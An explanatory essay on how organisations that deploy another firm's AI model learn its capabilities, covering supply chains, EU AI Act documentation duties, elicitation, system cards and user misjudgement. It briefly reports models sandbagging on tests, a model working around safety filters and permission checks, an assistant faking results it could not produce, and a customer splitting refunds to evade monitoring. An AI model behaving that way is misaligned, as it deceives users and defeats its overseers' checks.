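# How downstream deployers find out what their AI models can do

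## Who deploys an AI model, and what it means to know what it can do

A deployer is an organisation whose products or operations use an AI model that another organisation built. Most organisations that use AI are in this position. A bank with a chatbot on its website, for example, usually hasn't trained the model itself. It rents a model over the internet or downloads a copy, then adapts it with written instructions, connections to its own data and sometimes further training. The resulting system can often do things that nobody at the bank knows about, and it sometimes fails at tasks that staff assume it can do.

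For a long time the problem hardly arose. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes an early period in which one organisation, often one researcher, collected the data and chose, trained and tested the model. Organisations later began to outsource the data, and then the training. Outsourcing accelerated after 2022 because companies began to sell general-purpose models, which are trained on such a broad range of material that a business can adapt them to almost any task. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) contrasts these with older, single-purpose systems, whose developers and deployers often worked together and could both foresee most of what might go wrong. A general-purpose model has many abilities unrelated to the buyer's reason for buying it.

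### The chain from developer to user

Suppose an online furniture retailer's website has a customer-service assistant that answers typed questions and can look up customers' orders and issue refunds of up to 200 euros. The developer first trained the language model, a program that has learned from vast quantities of text to produce text in reply. The hosting provider, a cloud company, runs the model on its own computers and charges for each use. A software firm fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, in this case old customer-service conversations. The firm sells the adapted version to shops. The retailer is the deployer, and its customers are the users. It wrote the assistant's instructions and connected the model to its order database and payment software.

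Many chains have no modifying company in the middle, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that several deployers may work in sequence or in parallel. It concludes that no single actor has a complete picture of how the system works. Hopkins and colleagues draw the chain as a graph in which each point is a model or dataset, with arrows leading to whatever was made from it. A firm generally knows the points that feed directly into its own, perhaps those one step further back, and little beyond. The furniture retailer knows the software firm's product, but it probably does not know which data the developer used. It cannot work this out from the finished assistant, because the contributions mix together in a way that Hopkins and colleagues compare to a blended soup. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) warns that companies that modify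 models, as the software firm does, may also lack the information to spot the risks of their own changes.

The European Union's AI Act divides these roles a little differently. *Article 3* defines a deployer as a body "using an AI system under its authority", and a provider as one that develops a system or model, or has one developed, and brings it to market or into service under its own name. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) identifies three roles in the Act: the provider of the model, the provider of the system and the deployer. The furniture retailer is both system provider and deployer, because it assembled the assistant, put its own name on it and uses it. If it had bought a finished assistant and used it unchanged, it would be only a deployer. In everyday usage, "deployer" covers both cases, and that wider sense is more useful for asking what an organisation knows about the model it runs.

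Responsibility for a failure depends on which part failed. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, has a workable rule. It first identifies the component through which the harm acted, and then that component's supplier. If the assistant refunds the wrong customer because the retailer's own lookup code mixed up two accounts, the retailer is both deployer and supplier. If the record was clear and the model misread it, the supplier is a company further up the supply chain.

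### Model and system

A model takes in text and returns text. It cannot open a database or move money by itself. *Recital 97* of the AI Act, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, states that models are essential components of AI systems but are not systems on their own. The system in the example is the whole assistant, made up of the model and its instructions, tools, data, permissions and safeguards.

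Ordinary software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, joins these together. When a customer writes "my table arrived broken", the harness sends the message to the model along with the retailer's instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns a request to look up the order. The harness looks it up, adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again. If the model then requests a refund, the harness passes the request to the payment software. The loop runs until the model produces a final reply or uses up its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write on one task (a token is a word or a piece of a word). A model in a harness that lets it take actions like these is an agent.

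A deployer therefore learns little about what a model can do from its name alone. In Europe, the largest developers can show that they meet their legal duties by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its glossary, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Safety & Security Chapter*, allows for many versions of the same model, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. A developer's test of one version in one harness is evidence about that combination. Developers who follow the Code should take into account the software into which others will build the model, as far as they can reasonably foresee it, but they cannot foresee in detail how a furniture shop, for example, will connect the model to its refund system.

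### Able, inclined and allowed

Suppose nobody at the retailer has ever seen the assistant write a computer program. Perhaps the model can't, or perhaps it can but almost never does, because customers ask about sofas and the instructions tell it to discuss only customers' orders. Or it may write programs whenever a customer asks, but the harness has no tool to run them, so nothing happens and nobody notices.

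These explanations concern different properties of the system. Its capability is what it can do under some achievable set-up, whether or not anyone has seen it do so. Its propensity is what it tends to do when several actions are open to it. Its permissions are what the surrounding software and access rights let it do. The Code makes much the same distinctions in an appendix on sources of risk, which lists capabilities, propensities and "affordances", such as access to tools, computing power and the degree of human oversight. A model may be able to write code, but the system can run that code only if someone supplies a place to run it.

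People most often confuse permission with propensity, as with the 200-euro refund limit. If the payment software rejects any larger refund, the limit is a matter of permission and holds whatever text the model produces. If the limit exists only as a sentence in the assistant's instructions, it depends on the model's propensity to follow instructions, and a persistent customer may get past it. Nik Kale, a security specialist, calls such an instruction "a suggestion, not an enforcement mechanism" (quoted in CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot*, 2026).

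The magazine's reporters got Amazon's customer-service bot to carry out a small programming task, as people on social media had already done. A similar story about the restaurant chain Chipotle is disputed. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that developers found its ordering bot could write Python code, but Chipotle told CIO that the viral post was fake and that the bot has no such ability. The Amazon result still shows that a product a company thinks of as a customer-service bot can have a general-purpose model inside it.

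### The elicitation gap

Finding out what a model can do requires elicitation, the deliberate effort to bring out its best performance on a task. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual techniques. Testers write prompts that break a task into steps, give the model tools such as a command line, generate many answers and keep the best, place the model in a harness that lets it revise its work, or have several copies criticise one another. These techniques don't retrain the model, but according to research the institute cites, they improve performance about as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training.

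The elicitation gap is the difference between the best performance attainable from a model on a task and the performance so far observed:

G = A − O

Here A is the highest success rate that any achievable set-up would give, and O is the highest rate anyone has measured. Except when a small sample gives a lucky result, O cannot exceed A, so G is zero or more.

Suppose the retailer's engineers give the model twenty small programming tasks, with one plain request for each, and it completes three. O is 15 per cent. A colleague then lets it run its code, read the error messages and try again, and it completes eleven. O is now 55 per cent, but neither the model nor A has changed. The engineers have learned that the gap on the first day was at least 40 points. They do not know how large it is now, because any score they measure counts towards O, while A also depends on all the set-ups that nobody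 has tried. The gap can therefore be large even when the test results do not show it. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) describes the same situation geometrically, with the results so far forming an inner hull that better elicitation pushes outwards.

A success is therefore stronger evidence than a failure. One success proves that the model has the ability, provided it did not guess or recall a leaked answer. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it may also mean that the prompt was poor, the right tool was missing or the token budget was too small. The model may have declined to try, or it may have detected the test and underperformed, which the Code's glossary includes in its definition of deception. Failures are stronger evidence when testers have tried harder. If skilled testers still fail after weeks of work with good tools and a generous budget, rather than after a couple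 of quick prompts, a deployer can reasonably conclude that its customers will fail too.

For this reason, a statement about what a model can do means little without the set-up that produced it. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, argue that a capability claim that leaves out the set-up is a claim about a testing configuration. They imagine a medical study that puts plain questions to a small, cheap model with no tools or web search. The study's summary reports that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, a news headline shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads the headline cannot tell which model was tested or how.

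"Achievable" needs a limit too, which depends on whose efforts concern the deployer. A customer can only type into the chat window. An employee can add a tool or raise the token budget. Someone with a downloaded copy of the model can retrain it. Each of them has a different A, so the retailer's gap may be small for its customers but large for its own engineers. The Code similarly requires developers to match their elicitation to both the abilities of likely misusers and the expected context of use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

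### Two ways of being wrong

A deployer that overestimates its system gives it tasks it cannot do. Suppose the retailer lets the assistant judge damage claims from customers' photographs, but the assistant cannot tell a scratch from a shadow. The retailer then pays claims for undamaged sofas and rejects claims for tables that arrived broken, and its staff have to redo the work. The Code lists the use of a model for "applications that do not match its capabilities or propensities" as a source of risk. Customer complaints tend to reveal such errors, but a wrong answer that sounds plausible can go unnoticed for a long time.

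Underestimating a model is harmful because deployers design their controls around what they think it can do. Suppose the retailer's staff think the assistant is a lookup tool that handles one question at a time. They give it read access to every customer's orders because that is simpler than restricting it. The monitoring software raises an alarm at rude language and at any refund above 200 euros, and once a week somebody reads twenty conversations to check the tone. These controls are sensible for a lookup tool. But if the assistant can plan a series of steps, a customer might get it to pay out 900 euros as five refunds of 180 without setting off an alarm. It might also work through thousands of order records in one session, with nothing in the software to stop it. The permissions, monitoring and human review all rest on the same mistaken assumption, so they are likely to fail together.

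Ordinary business reports may not reveal that people are using a shop's chatbot for programming. Kale, a practitioner, estimates in the CIO article that a routine customer question takes 200 to 300 tokens and a programming request more than 2,000. He says that cost reports miss the difference because the software records both as customer conversations. Another specialist in the same article doubts that many people would bother to misuse a shop's chatbot in this way. A retailer that underestimates its assistant may also go on paying people for work that the assistant could do.

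A deployer can easily overestimate and underestimate the same assistant, trusting it with photographs it cannot judge while wrongly assuming it cannot write code.

### When an old picture goes stale

Even an accurate picture of what a model can do holds only for the set-up it was based on. Four changes can put it out of date: a model swap, fine-tuning, new tools, and longer or cheaper running time. The Code lists three of these among the grounds on which a developer must revise its risk report on a model: further training after the main training run, access to additional tools, and an increase in the computing power the model uses while it works. A model swap is not among those grounds, but the Code requires a full risk assessment before a new model goes on sale. These duties fall on the developers that signed the Code. The furniture retailer has no equivalent duty under it and may not know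 about some of the changes.

In a model swap, a different version or a different model replaces the one behind the product. The developer may retire the old version, or the hosting provider may redirect requests to a newer one, with or without an announcement. Hopkins and colleagues point out that an upstream update can make a downstream product behave unexpectedly, and that the downstream firm may be unable to reverse the effect. Fine-tuning may also happen without the retailer's knowledge, when the software firm trains its version on new conversations and ships the result as a routine improvement.

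Deployers more often add new tools themselves. For example, an engineer at the retailer gives the assistant a way to run short programs so that it can add up the items on a long invoice. The assistant can then run the programs it was already able to write.

A deployer can let an assistant run longer without adding any new component. The retailer may have set a small token budget when tokens were expensive, so the assistant stopped after three or four steps. Then the price falls and somebody raises the limit, mainly so that customers with complicated orders no longer get cut off. This changes only one number in a settings file, but the assistant can now take fifty steps on a single request.

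## What the developer's documents tell a deployer

The furniture retailer's engineers would normally start with what the developer has published. A system card is a long report, released with a new model, on the developer's tests of its abilities, risks and behaviour. A release announcement is a shorter text for customers. Interface documentation explains how to send the model a request, how to describe a tool to it, how much text fits into one request and what that costs. Benchmark scores, the results of standard tests for comparing models, appear in many of these documents and on outside testers' websites.

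Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues at IBM write in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) that an organisation acquiring a model often gets only documentation or white papers from the developer, plus public benchmarks. They offer this as an observation and don't count how often it happens. They add that benchmarks tend not to reflect the use a firm has in mind. For example, a rate of false summaries that matters little for film reviews may matter a great deal for legal contracts.

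### One card from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is among the more thorough documents a deployer could hope for. Anthropic, an American developer, published it on 1 September, and it runs to more than 200 pages. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is on general sale and blocks certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos blocks fewer of them, and only vetted customers can use it directly.

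About forty pages cover capabilities, including programming, mathematics, web research, office work, health care and operating a computer through its screen. Anthropic reports that the model did better than the previous models on most of these tests. The largest gains were in command-line work for science and engineering, in computer use and in long professional tasks. On programming tests in which the model works as an agent, it matched or beat its predecessor at roughly half the cost per task.

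Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. It notes whether it tested Fable, which shows what ordinary customers get, or Mythos, which shows what the underlying model can do. For other companies' models, it generally copied figures that those companies or public leaderboards had published. Two numbers in the same comparison may therefore come from different harnesses and token budgets, so a retailer choosing between suppliers can't attribute the whole difference to the models.

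Several of the findings matter for a shop assistant that can issue refunds, but none of them comes from the shop's own set-up:

| What Anthropic reports | Where the result comes from | What the retailer still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| The model declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did, and gives both more right and more wrong answers | Questions it had to answer without looking anything up | How often it invents a delivery date when it has the order record in front of it |
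| Safety instructions improved its handling of harmful requests | Anthropic's own chat website, with Anthropic's instructions | How it behaves under the retailer's instructions |
| It accepts claims of authority that it cannot check somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 | An automated audit of its behaviour | Whether a customer who claims to be the store manager gets a refund |
| In fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs, it worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, or started helper agents with those checks switched off | Monitoring of Anthropic's internal use | How it reacts when the retailer's payment software rejects a refund |

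Anthropic has neither the retailer's order database nor its refund tool, so it could not have filled in the last column. But its findings can help the retailer's engineers decide what to test. For example, an engineer who has read about the claims of authority could pretend to be the store manager in the chat window.

A deployer can miss an ability that the developer has published. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 has the strongest overall cyber abilities of any model it had released, and its safeguards allow every customer to use it to look for security flaws in program code. A furniture shop that rents the model to answer customers' questions may not know this, because someone interested in refunds might see no reason to read the chapter on cybersecurity.

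The test set-up can also make a card's results harder to apply in other ways. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production. The model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Customers using the ordinary product may see more refusals, but the result indicates how the model might behave if the safeguards fail. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reports as its main finding that, "with the right tools and access", the model can discover unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Deployers have to work out for themselves whether the tools they have connected are the right ones.

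Outside testers add a second opinion, though usually on a narrow question. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 before its release (METR, 2026). Over ten business days of access, it used five tasks, mainly to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR did not try to verify whether the model stayed within the limits in Anthropic's policies, or to assess whether it had particular alignment properties, which concern how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The evaluation was not meant to cover customer service, so a furniture retailer would find little about it in the summary.

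If a model card does not mention an ability, that is weak evidence that the model lacks it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected. Developers also put most effort into testing for abilities that could cause a catastrophe or help sell the product, so they are less likely to look for others, such as the ability to split one refund into five smaller ones.

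### Announcements and scores

Release announcements reach more people than system cards, and developers write them partly to sell their models. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that one early tester used the model to move 680,000 lines of code to a new system in under a day, a job that would have taken an engineering team weeks. A deployer can't tell from this anecdote how often similar attempts fail or how much the tester helped. Another example is more useful because it includes a count. Anthropic asked the model to shorten a web application's loading times, and the model succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts.

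Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes achievements even further from a shop's concerns. During testing, the models solved two open problems in black hole physics and wrote a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. These results don't help the retailer decide whether the assistant can judge a photograph of a scratched table, but they make it hard to keep thinking of the model as a lookup tool.

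The line in an announcement that matters most to a deployer can look minor. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) presents a mid-priced model as faster than its predecessor and cheaper for most work, at the same price per token. The new model scores 70.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work by agents, up from 10.3 per cent for its predecessor. Anthropic also mentions that the new model's cybersecurity abilities are comparable to those of the larger Opus 5, so it is the first Sonnet model to launch with the kind of cyber safeguards developed for the most capable models. A retailer that read the announcement only for price and speed might approve the change without seeing a reason to review its assistant's permissions.

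Scores from independent testers make models easier to compare, provided that the reader also looks at what the scores cost to obtain. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives that model 65 points on an index that combines several benchmarks, against a median of 40 for comparable models. At the "max" effort setting, the model took about 44 minutes and cost $26.54 per task, and it produced 275 million tokens over the whole index, nearly four times the median. A furniture shop would not spend that much to answer a question about a late delivery, and if it runs the model at a lower setting, this score does not describe its set-up.

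### What European law requires

Article 53(1)(b) of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to document each model, keep the documentation up to date and make it available to any firm that intends to integrate the model into its own AI system. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when it took effect. It does not cover freely licensed open models, except the most capable ones, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

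The furniture retailer can rely on this article because the retailer is a system provider as well as a deployer. A shop that was only a deployer would depend on whatever information its vendor passed on.

The documentation must give the receiving firm a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII sets out the minimum contents. They include:

- the tasks that the developer intends the model to perform, and the kinds of system that firms can build it into
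- the rules on acceptable use, the licence and the release date
- the model's architecture and size
- the forms of input and output it handles, and their maximum length
- the tools and instructions that a firm needs in order to integrate it
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer selected them

The list in Annex XII does not include test results. They belong in the fuller technical file described in Annex XI, which developers prepare for the EU's AI Office and national authorities. For models with systemic risk, that file must include evaluation results. A developer could argue that it has met the Annex XII minimum without giving a customer any test results, but it would then have to explain how the customer could get a good understanding of the model's capabilities.

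The Commission's Code of Practice puts both sets of information into one Model Documentation Form, which marks who should receive each item. Developers who have signed the Code also agree to answer further questions from downstream firms, normally within 14 days, if the firms need the answers to understand the model or comply with the Act. This may be more useful to a deployer than the form, because the deployer can ask about its own case, for example whether the developer has tested the model with tools that move money. However, a developer that has not signed the Code can show in another way that it complies with the Act.

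For high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, Article 25(4) also requires the company that provides the system and its supplier to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The Act phases in its high-risk rules later than its duties for model developers. A shop's customer-service assistant would not normally be high-risk, so the retailer would have to negotiate any such terms without being able to rely on Article 25(4).

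### The case of recruitment software

In November 2026, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues examined in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* whether these rules give a downstream company what it needs. They considered software that extracts information from CVs, scores applicants and draws up a shortlist, using another company's general-purpose model for several of these steps. A human recruiter makes the final decision. With staff of an Italian bank, they turned the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems into a checklist of 94 items and 488 questions.

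Many of the questions are hard to answer from outside the model. One is what the system's score is meant to measure and how the system computes it, including the steps that a supplier's component performs. A company using a closed model can delete parts of a CV and see how the score changes, or submit invented applicants who differ in only one respect. A company using an open model can also examine its internal workings. In both cases, the recruitment software's provider remains legally responsible for showing that the software meets the requirements.

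Punzi and colleagues argue that the Code leaves this company's information gaps largely open. In their reading, Annex XII contains only high-level information and is a strict subset of Annex XI, and the Code's form mostly follows the same division. Agreements under Article 25(4) could fill these gaps, but large developers have far more bargaining power than most of their customers. The Act encourages the AI Office to publish voluntary model terms for these agreements, but it had not yet done so. Other bodies have drafted sample clauses, including a group working on public procurement with the Commission's support.

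Their legal argument is persuasive on what the documents must contain, but weaker as evidence of what happens in practice, because they did not count how often companies asked for information and failed to get it. Six of the fifteen authors also work at the bank, which would benefit from fuller disclosure.

### Reasons for withholding

Article 53(1)(b) itself protects trade secrets and confidential business information. A developer may have invested heavily in its training methods and choice of data, and a document that goes to thousands of customers will soon reach its competitors. Public authorities, by contrast, have a duty of confidentiality. Punzi and colleagues accept that limits on disclosure may be proportionate but point out that they leave downstream firms with less evidence.

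There is also a security argument for withholding some details. If a developer published in full the prompts and tools that make its model best at breaking into computers, it would be giving people instructions for misuse. Publishing exactly which requests get past the safeguards would do the same.

Both arguments are strong for training methods and dangerous abilities but much weaker for everyday abilities. A developer could publish the harness, token budget and number of attempts behind an invoice-reading test without giving much away to a rival or a criminal. These are the details a deployer most needs to interpret a score.

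Developers differ widely in how much they disclose. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers score developers out of 100, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may reflect new questions and newly included companies. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which covers 30 agents, found that most of their developers share little about safety and evaluations.

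These indexes measure what developers publish, not whether deployers read it or can use it. Piorkowski and colleagues think it unlikely that any one person in an organisation will know every risk, when it applies and how to reduce it. At the retailer, the engineer who can follow a 200-page system card may not know how the refund process works, and the manager who runs that process will probably never open the card.

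### What the developer cannot see

Even a developer that disclosed everything it knew could not tell the retailer what the retailer's assistant can do, because the developer sees only the text that the harness sends to the model and the model's replies, such as a request to issue a refund. It does not see whether the retailer's payment software accepts the request or whether an employee checks it.

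Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how much a developer can miss when customers use its models through an interface. The company analysed 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls (requests by a model to use a tool) from these customers. It had to study each call in isolation because it has no reliable way to group calls into sessions. It could not determine whether the financial trades its models ordered took place. It thought many of the apparent data thefts were probably security tests. An agent that seemed to be working alone may also have had a person reviewing its output at a later stage that Anthropic could not see.

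Anthropic can follow complete sessions in Claude Code, its own programming product, where it also controls the surrounding software. So developers tend to know most about how their models behave in their own products, which may have little in common with those of a deployer such as a furniture shop.

Closer inspection would raise privacy problems. A retailer may not want its supplier to read customers' conversations, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from inspecting the tool calls, so Anthropic had a model classify them. Anthropic recommends research into ways to link requests while preserving privacy. A developer may see even less when a separate cloud company runs the model, as in the retailer's case, and it cannot see how a downloaded copy is used unless someone reports back.

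If the customer who obtains 900 euros as five refunds of 180 opens a new chat for each one, the developer receives five sets of polite and apparently unrelated requests. The retailer can see from its payment records that the money went to the same person. The pattern probably wouldn't appear in a study like Anthropic's either, which leaves out any group of similar actions that too few customers share.

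## How people come to underestimate or overestimate a model they use

Most people learn what an AI system can do by using it. An employee of a furniture retailer watches the company's AI assistant answer a few dozen questions and infers how it would handle the thousands of others that customers might ask. But she learned to generalise like this by judging other people, and a language model's strengths and weaknesses don't go together the way a person's do.

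### Guessing from a few answers

An adult who can do calculus can almost certainly add up a bill, and one who gets the bill wrong will probably do badly at calculus. Success at a hard task is therefore strong evidence that a person has high ability, and failure at an easy one is strong evidence of low ability. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue that people reason about AI in the same way, and they call this habit human projection. The habit misleads people whenever the tasks they find hard are not the ones the model fails.

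They tested the idea with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82 per cent of them, while the average person solved 67 per cent, and its results did not correlate with how hard people found each problem. Participants asked to predict its results still expected more failures on the problems that people find hard, though this effect was about half as strong as when other participants predicted a person's results. A mistake on an easy problem also lowered their expectations more than a mistake on a hard one. If the retailer's assistant miscounts the chairs in an order, staff may stop trusting it with anything else, including writing a short program that would count them correctly.

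*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) presents a larger collection of such guesses. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers call the pattern in these revisions the human generalization function. They gathered 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic.

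For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change anyone's estimate for the other. People saw no connection, for example, between a question about a television sitcom and one in arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to find pairs that would make people revise their estimates, and concentrated on those. It predicted a 46 per cent chance that a wrong answer would change someone's belief about another question, compared with 32 per cent for a right answer.

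Vafa and colleagues then compared the predicted beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. For a user who needs to be only 50 per cent sure before relying on a model, GPT-4 matched expectations best. For a user who needs to be 99 per cent sure, it came last. The differences at that end were small, with scores from 0.379 to 0.392, and they depend on a trained stand-in for human beliefs. The models are also long out of date. The result that has aged better is a piece of arithmetic about what happens when people choose the work:

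P = Σ h(x) · t(x)

Of the work people give a model, P is the share it gets right, and h(x) is the share made up of questions of kind x. The value t(x) is 1 if the model answers that kind of question correctly and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose one assistant can track parcels and visibly fails at everything else. The retailer uses it only for parcels, so all its answers are correct. A second assistant can also explain warranties, but it cannot judge photographs of damage. The retailer sees its good answers on warranties and gives it all three jobs in equal shares, so only two thirds of its answers are correct. The second assistant is at least as good at every task, yet a customer is more likely to get a wrong answer from it. It also does more useful work, so whether the retailer is worse off depends on how much harm the mistakes do.

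Later experiments suggest that people often treat a system as having one overall level of quality. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants expected an AI's abilities at different tasks to be correlated, even after seeing evidence against it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how far people's opinion of an AI carries over from one task to the next. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated assistant whose answers were scripted to be right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel planning and 90 per cent on questions about pictures. For every 10 points higher that participants rated the assistant at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next.

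Biswas and colleagues assume that a rational user would infer nothing from one task about the other, because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since someone who knows nothing about an assistant can reasonably treat its grammar as a weak clue to how well it plans travel. Judging one ability by another is riskier at the retailer, where the assistant writes polite, fluent replies about everything, so staff who admire the prose may trust its judgment about a scratched table.

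Strange mistakes put people off more than ordinary ones. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 parents and expectant parents useless answers from a parenting-advice chatbot. One group saw mistakes a person might make, such as explaining where to fit a car seat when asked which brand to buy. The other group saw equally useless answers that strayed further from the question. Afterwards, 49 per cent of the first group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39 per cent of the second.

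In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants used a tool less after they had seen it make more errors. In an exploratory analysis, whether the errors came on easy or hard tasks mattered mainly to people who rarely follow news and other content about AI, so familiarity with AI may make users less sensitive to this difference. Even experienced users face what *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes as pockets of competence next to holes of error. Small changes in wording or formatting can turn a success into a failure, so users can learn little from a good average about whether the next request will succeed.

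### Mistakes about tools

People also misjudge what a system is connected to. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves and colleagues, 2025) examines conversations from 2023 and 2024 on a public website that offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The assistant on that site had no tools and could not open web pages, run code, accept files or remember earlier conversations.

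The researchers had a language model screen 11,429 conversations about Python programming, then checked 754 candidates by hand. In 450 of those 754, a user's request presupposed an ability that the assistant lacked. For example, some users pasted in a web address and told the assistant to fetch the data from it.

O'Brien and colleagues found misconceptions about what the assistant could do in about 4 per cent of the conversations screened. This isn't an error rate for users, because the researchers counted only eight unambiguous kinds of misconception and some people may have been testing the assistant. The assistant's replies are more worrying. It refused outright in only a minority of these conversations. In others it hedged, or it made up a result as if it had done what the user asked, which gave the user no reason to revise the belief behind the request. Among the most common misconceptions,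 the assistant refused least often where a result was easiest to fake.

Many current assistants have these tools, but a user can't always tell from the chat window whether a particular one does. OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT subscribers a way to run Python code in 2023, first as an option and later by default. The same expectation could therefore be right on one website and wrong on another that used the same model. A manager who learned in 2023 that chatbots can't run code may now underestimate the retailer's assistant by assuming that it still can't.

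Users seldom turn to the supplier to learn what a model can do. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot inside a web browser. The participants had learned their methods through trial and error, from friends and on social media, and none mentioned guidance from the supplier. When Copilot failed to find something, they often blamed their own wording. Someone who blames the prompt tries again, so this can keep people from dismissing a system too early, but it can also keep them rewording a request the system cannot fulfil.

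### Why a wrong picture lasts

Even when people see good evidence, they revise their opinions slowly. Biswas and colleagues showed their participants the correct answer after every question, asked them to estimate the assistant's accuracy again, and compared each change with the one that probability theory prescribes:

Δb = (f − m) / (n + t)

Here Δb is the change in belief, f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and m is the belief beforehand. The number n measures how firm the opening belief was, as a count of imagined earlier answers, and t is the number of answers seen so far, including the latest.

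Suppose an employee thinks the assistant has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and holds that view as firmly as if she had already seen four answers. Under the formula, one correct answer should raise her estimate by 10 percentage points (0.5 divided by 5), to 60 per cent. Participants moved about half as far as they should have, which in her case would mean 55 per cent. Few workplaces offer such clear feedback. At the retailer, nobody gives the correct answer after each conversation.

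A low opinion of a model can also keep people from seeing the evidence that would correct it. Suppose that in 2025 an engineer at the retailer asked the assistant to add up two long invoices, and it got both wrong. The company went back to adding up invoices by hand. A newer model could now do the job, but nobody gives it invoices because everybody still believes the assistant can't do them, even though the engineer who tried it may have left.

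Overestimates can also persist after repeated use. Dreyfuss and Raux had participants assign 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or an AI, and showed them only the result of the one they had picked. The AI solved 66 per cent of both the problems people find easy and those they find hard, while people solved 78 per cent of the easy ones and 23 per cent of the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34 per cent of participants ended up giving it every problem, and 55 per cent chose the best split. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 15 per cent gave it every problem and 73 per cent chose the best split. Each group had fewer than 60 members, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

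Workflows also preserve outdated opinions of a model, because designers build them around what a model could do at the time. The retailer's website might make customers choose from a menu and ask one short question at a time because an earlier model lost track of long complaints. If nobody repeats the old trial with the replacement, it receives only short questions, and anyone who reads the transcripts concludes that short questions are all it can handle. None of these experiments followed a company through a change of model, so it is hard to say how common this is.

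### Unused autonomy

Anthropic's February 2026 study of its own customers provides indirect evidence that people leave a model's existing abilities unused. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code, its programming agent, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. Half of these turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

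Turn lengths increased smoothly, although Anthropic released new models during those months. If better models had been the only cause, turn lengths should have jumped at each release. Anthropic concludes that its models could already handle more autonomy than users were giving them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang".

Users also gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among those with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5 per cent of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9 per cent among more experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve every action and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

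That explanation is plausible, but people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting or more skilled from the start. The product also asks for approval by default, so some of the change may come from people discovering that they can turn this off. Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, because users may have attempted more ambitious projects and Anthropic kept improving the software around the model. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, while the number of users doubled. The models had not become less capable, so turn length evidently depends a good deal on who uses the product and for what.

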